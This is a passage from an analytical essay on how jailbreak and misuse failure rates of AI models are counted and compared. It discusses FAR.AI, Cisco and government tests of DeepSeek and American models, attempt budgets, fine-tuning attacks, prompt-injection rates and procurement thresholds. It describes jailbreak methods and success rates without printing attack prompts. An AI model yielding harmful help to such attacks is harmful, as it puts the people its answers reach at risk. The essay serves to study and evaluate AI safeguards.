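The two rankings can therefore disagree about a heavily guarded model. When FAR.AI sent its 360 requests to Fable 5 without an attack, filters at the API blocked all of them before the model could answer. Blocking requests could only help Fable 5's score in FAR.AI's test, because the test has no harmless requests. In the Safety Index, the same filters would lower its score if they also blocked harmless questions about biology, as they did when Anthropic first released the model.

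This effect can be large and can change within weeks. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models' responses over time to 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. With a 75% weight on refusals, that change alone would add five points to a score like the one above, almost three times the gap between J and K.

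### Tests of DeepSeek's models

Failure rates have also played a part in the debate over Chinese AI models, particularly DeepSeek's. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported a 100% attack success rate for DeepSeek R1. Fortune (2025) described the test as 50 common jailbreak prompts, all of which worked. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on 50 requests from the public HarmBench set.

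The second description implies that the denominator is 50 goals. An algorithm of this kind can make many attempts at each goal, so the result doesn't mean that every attempt worked. With 50 successes out of 50, the true success rate on similar requests under the same attack is probably above 94%.

The 100% also does not mean that R1 answered every harmful request. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard sends HarmBench's requests to models directly, whereas the original benchmark disguises them with 16 attack methods and uses a different judge, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* explains. On HELM's version, R1 scored 0.47 out of 1 in November 2025, according to Future of Life Institute (2025), so it responded safely about half the time. GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92, but Grok-4, another American model, scored 0.40.

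In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared the two countries' models more directly. It reported that R1-0528, an updated R1, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, while the American reference models complied with 8%. (*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) uses the center's newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

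That gap of almost twelvefold applies only to the number of attempts the center used. If each attempt at any request had an independent 8% chance of succeeding against the American models, their rate would also reach 94% after 34 attempts.

The gap can also disappear if attackers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. *Illusory Safety* (2025), another FAR.AI study, allowed fine-tuning and found that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a version of R1 were all vulnerable. This comparison matters for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, but not for someone who can only type into a chatbot.

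FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model blocked every harmful request sent without an attack, but three simple attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field. One of these attacks was a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model. It took about 15 minutes of work and needed no changes. The researchers used DeepSeek's official API, so the results reflect any filters applied there.

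Their post does not state how many requests they used. The overall rates of 100%, 99.6% and 99.6% would fit 250 requests, 50 in each of five fields, with one failure for each of the last two attacks, but other totals would fit too.

The cloud company Ubicloud used older tests and got a very different result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model scored 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks made with PAIR and GCG, and 84.42 for refusing harmful requests. If the 93.5 is the percentage of jailbreaks that failed, about 6.5% worked, compared with almost all of those in FAR.AI's test. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100 and 98.54 on these tests, and Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model, scored 100 and 98.12.

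Some conclusions hold across these methods. In every test, attacks could get harmful answers from DeepSeek's models, and those models did worse than the best American models in each comparison that did not allow fine-tuning. But the gap ranges from a few percentage points to more than 80. The evidence is weaker for the general claim that American models resist misuse better than Chinese ones, because R1 outscored Grok-4 on direct requests and Kimi K2.6 nearly matched Opus 4.8.

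Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims from evaluative ones. The claim that R1 failed on all 50 requests is descriptive. Making the evaluative claim that R1 is less safe than its rivals also requires an argument that the test measures the right thing.

The ranking of other models can also change with the test method. Cisco later tested 15 models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could respond to refusals. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1 were more than 54 percentage points higher in conversations, while the rates for three Amazon models were lower. A buyer who saw only the single-message results could choose the wrong model for a chatbot.

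### Thresholds in law, company policy and procurement

The best-known numerical thresholds in AI law measure the computing power used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, from 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. These thresholds determine which models the rules cover but do not limit how often a model may give a harmful answer.

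Company frameworks mostly concern what a model can do. Anthropic's August risk report describes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

FAR.AI has proposed something closer to a limit on jailbreaks. Under its Minimal Standard, no known or easily found attack of certain kinds should reliably get dangerous help from a model. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require this when they buy AI systems. Its test has a clear unit and threshold. An attack counts against a model if it works on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a field (75%), but not if it works on 53. Moving the threshold between 60% and 90% did not change the order of the four models, but it could change whether a particular model passes.

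The standard also leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. A model that passes has met a minimum, but a skilled attacker may still break it easily.

VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about prompt injection by spring 2026 and found no common standard. It advises buyers to run their own tests and set a pass threshold. If a company rejected any agent with an attack success rate above 5%, then based on Anthropic's coding test results, Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking would fail without filters (7.03% of attempts) and pass with them (2.09%). Even with filters, it would fail if the company instead counted the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts (37.5%).

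OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would pass the same rule, because its robustness score of 0.963 corresponds to a failure rate of 3.7%. But that score comes from attacks OpenAI already knew about, while the attacker in Anthropic's coding test adapted to the model. Reporting robustness rather than failures also makes a decline look smaller. GPT-5.5's score was 3.5 percentage points below the previous model's 0.998, but its failure rate was about 18 times as high.

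VentureBeat also warns buyers who plan to use the API not to accept a rate measured on a finished product, because Anthropic supplies the model through the API without the same safeguards. A contract that sets a threshold therefore has to specify the configuration as well as the unit.

### What a report should state

In practice, readers need seven pieces of information to apply Chouldechova and colleagues' framework to a published rate:

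- **Eligible requests:** where the requests came from, how many there are in each category, and which rules decided what to include.
- **Unit:** whether the rate counts attempts, goals, conversations, users or something else.
- **Attempt budget:** the largest number of attempts per goal, and whether the attacker could learn from failures.
- **Exclusions:** how many cases the testers removed, why, and what the rate would be with them included.
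- **Configuration:** the model version, system prompt, reasoning setting, tools, filters and test date. SecureBio found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days.
- **Judge:** the exact criterion, and the judge's error rates for each model and attack.
- **Raw counts:** the numerator and denominator for each category, as well as the percentage.

For the invented log at the beginning, this would take only a few sentences. The testers sent 100 harmful requests to the model through its public API, with the default filters, on a stated date. They tried each request ten times and excluded no attempts. The model refused 840 times. The judge, whose error rates the testers report, marked 80 responses to 40 different requests as unsafe. A reader could calculate the rates of 8%, 40% and 50% from these figures and choose the one that fits their decision.

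Timm and colleagues meet most of these requirements. They report the number of requests in each field, the stages of testing, each model's reasoning setting, and the judge's errors by field and by model. They also disclose that they first screened attacks on Fable 5 and Sol at a medium reasoning level, but on Gemini and Grok at a high one. They expect more reasoning to make a model harder to break, so this difference should have disadvantaged Fable 5 and Sol, the two models that did best.

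Testers have good reasons to keep some details private. Gray Swan does not publish its test questions, so that developers cannot train models on them, and FAR.AI shares its full report only with governments, developers and established researchers. But keeping those details private is no reason to omit counts, budgets and exclusions, which reveal nothing that would help an attacker.

### Objections

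Decision-makers often say they need one number. A minister or a purchasing manager can't study seven pieces of information for every model, and without an official summary they may rely on a worse one from a headline. MLCommons gives a single grade, but it warns that a good grade means only that a system's risk is no higher than that of a reference group of current models. If the reference group improves, the same system could get a lower grade.

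An average over several tests can also hide a large difference on one of them. HELM's average over five safety tests was 0.98 for GPT-5, 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.87 for R1, which suggests modest differences. On HarmBench, one of the five tests, the three models scored 0.98, 0.65 and 0.47. Without HarmBench, the averages of all six models in the comparison would lie between 0.95 and 0.98, so nearly all the differences between them came from that test. A summary score is still useful if the publisher lists the component scores and their weights beside it, because a buyer with different priorities can then recalculate it.

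Developers face different threats, so there is a good argument for several tests, each with a stated purpose, rather than one common test that would be unfair to some of them. A company whose agents browse the web has to worry about prompt injection, while one that sells a chatbot for schools may care more about self-harm. But these differences don't justify letting every developer choose its own denominator. FAR.AI points out that developers have usually compared a model with its predecessor, which can show improvement but not whether the model is more secure than a competitor's.

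Testing models on the same requests matters especially for misuse, because attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. In FAR.AI's test without any attack, at least one of the four models answered between 15 and 17 of the 360 requests within ten attempts, and Grok by itself answered 15. The other three models' refusals made almost no difference to someone who could use all four. This assumes that Grok's answers are useful, but Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate.

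The most serious objection is that for some harms a single success matters more than any rate. If one working set of instructions could lead to mass deaths, it matters little that 99.9% of attempts failed. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to grade each jailbreak by severity, much as security researchers grade software flaws. The grade would depend on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

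Such a grade is more useful than a rate for deciding how urgently to fix a known jailbreak. But it cannot describe jailbreaks that nobody has found, and the number found depends on how hard people looked. Timm and colleagues estimate that their techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. If the 1,000 random attacks were a fair sample of these, finding no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Sol would rule out a share above about 0.3%. There could still be 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. If regulators penalized companies for every severe jailbreak found, regardless of how many attacks had been tried, the companies that tested least would have the best records.
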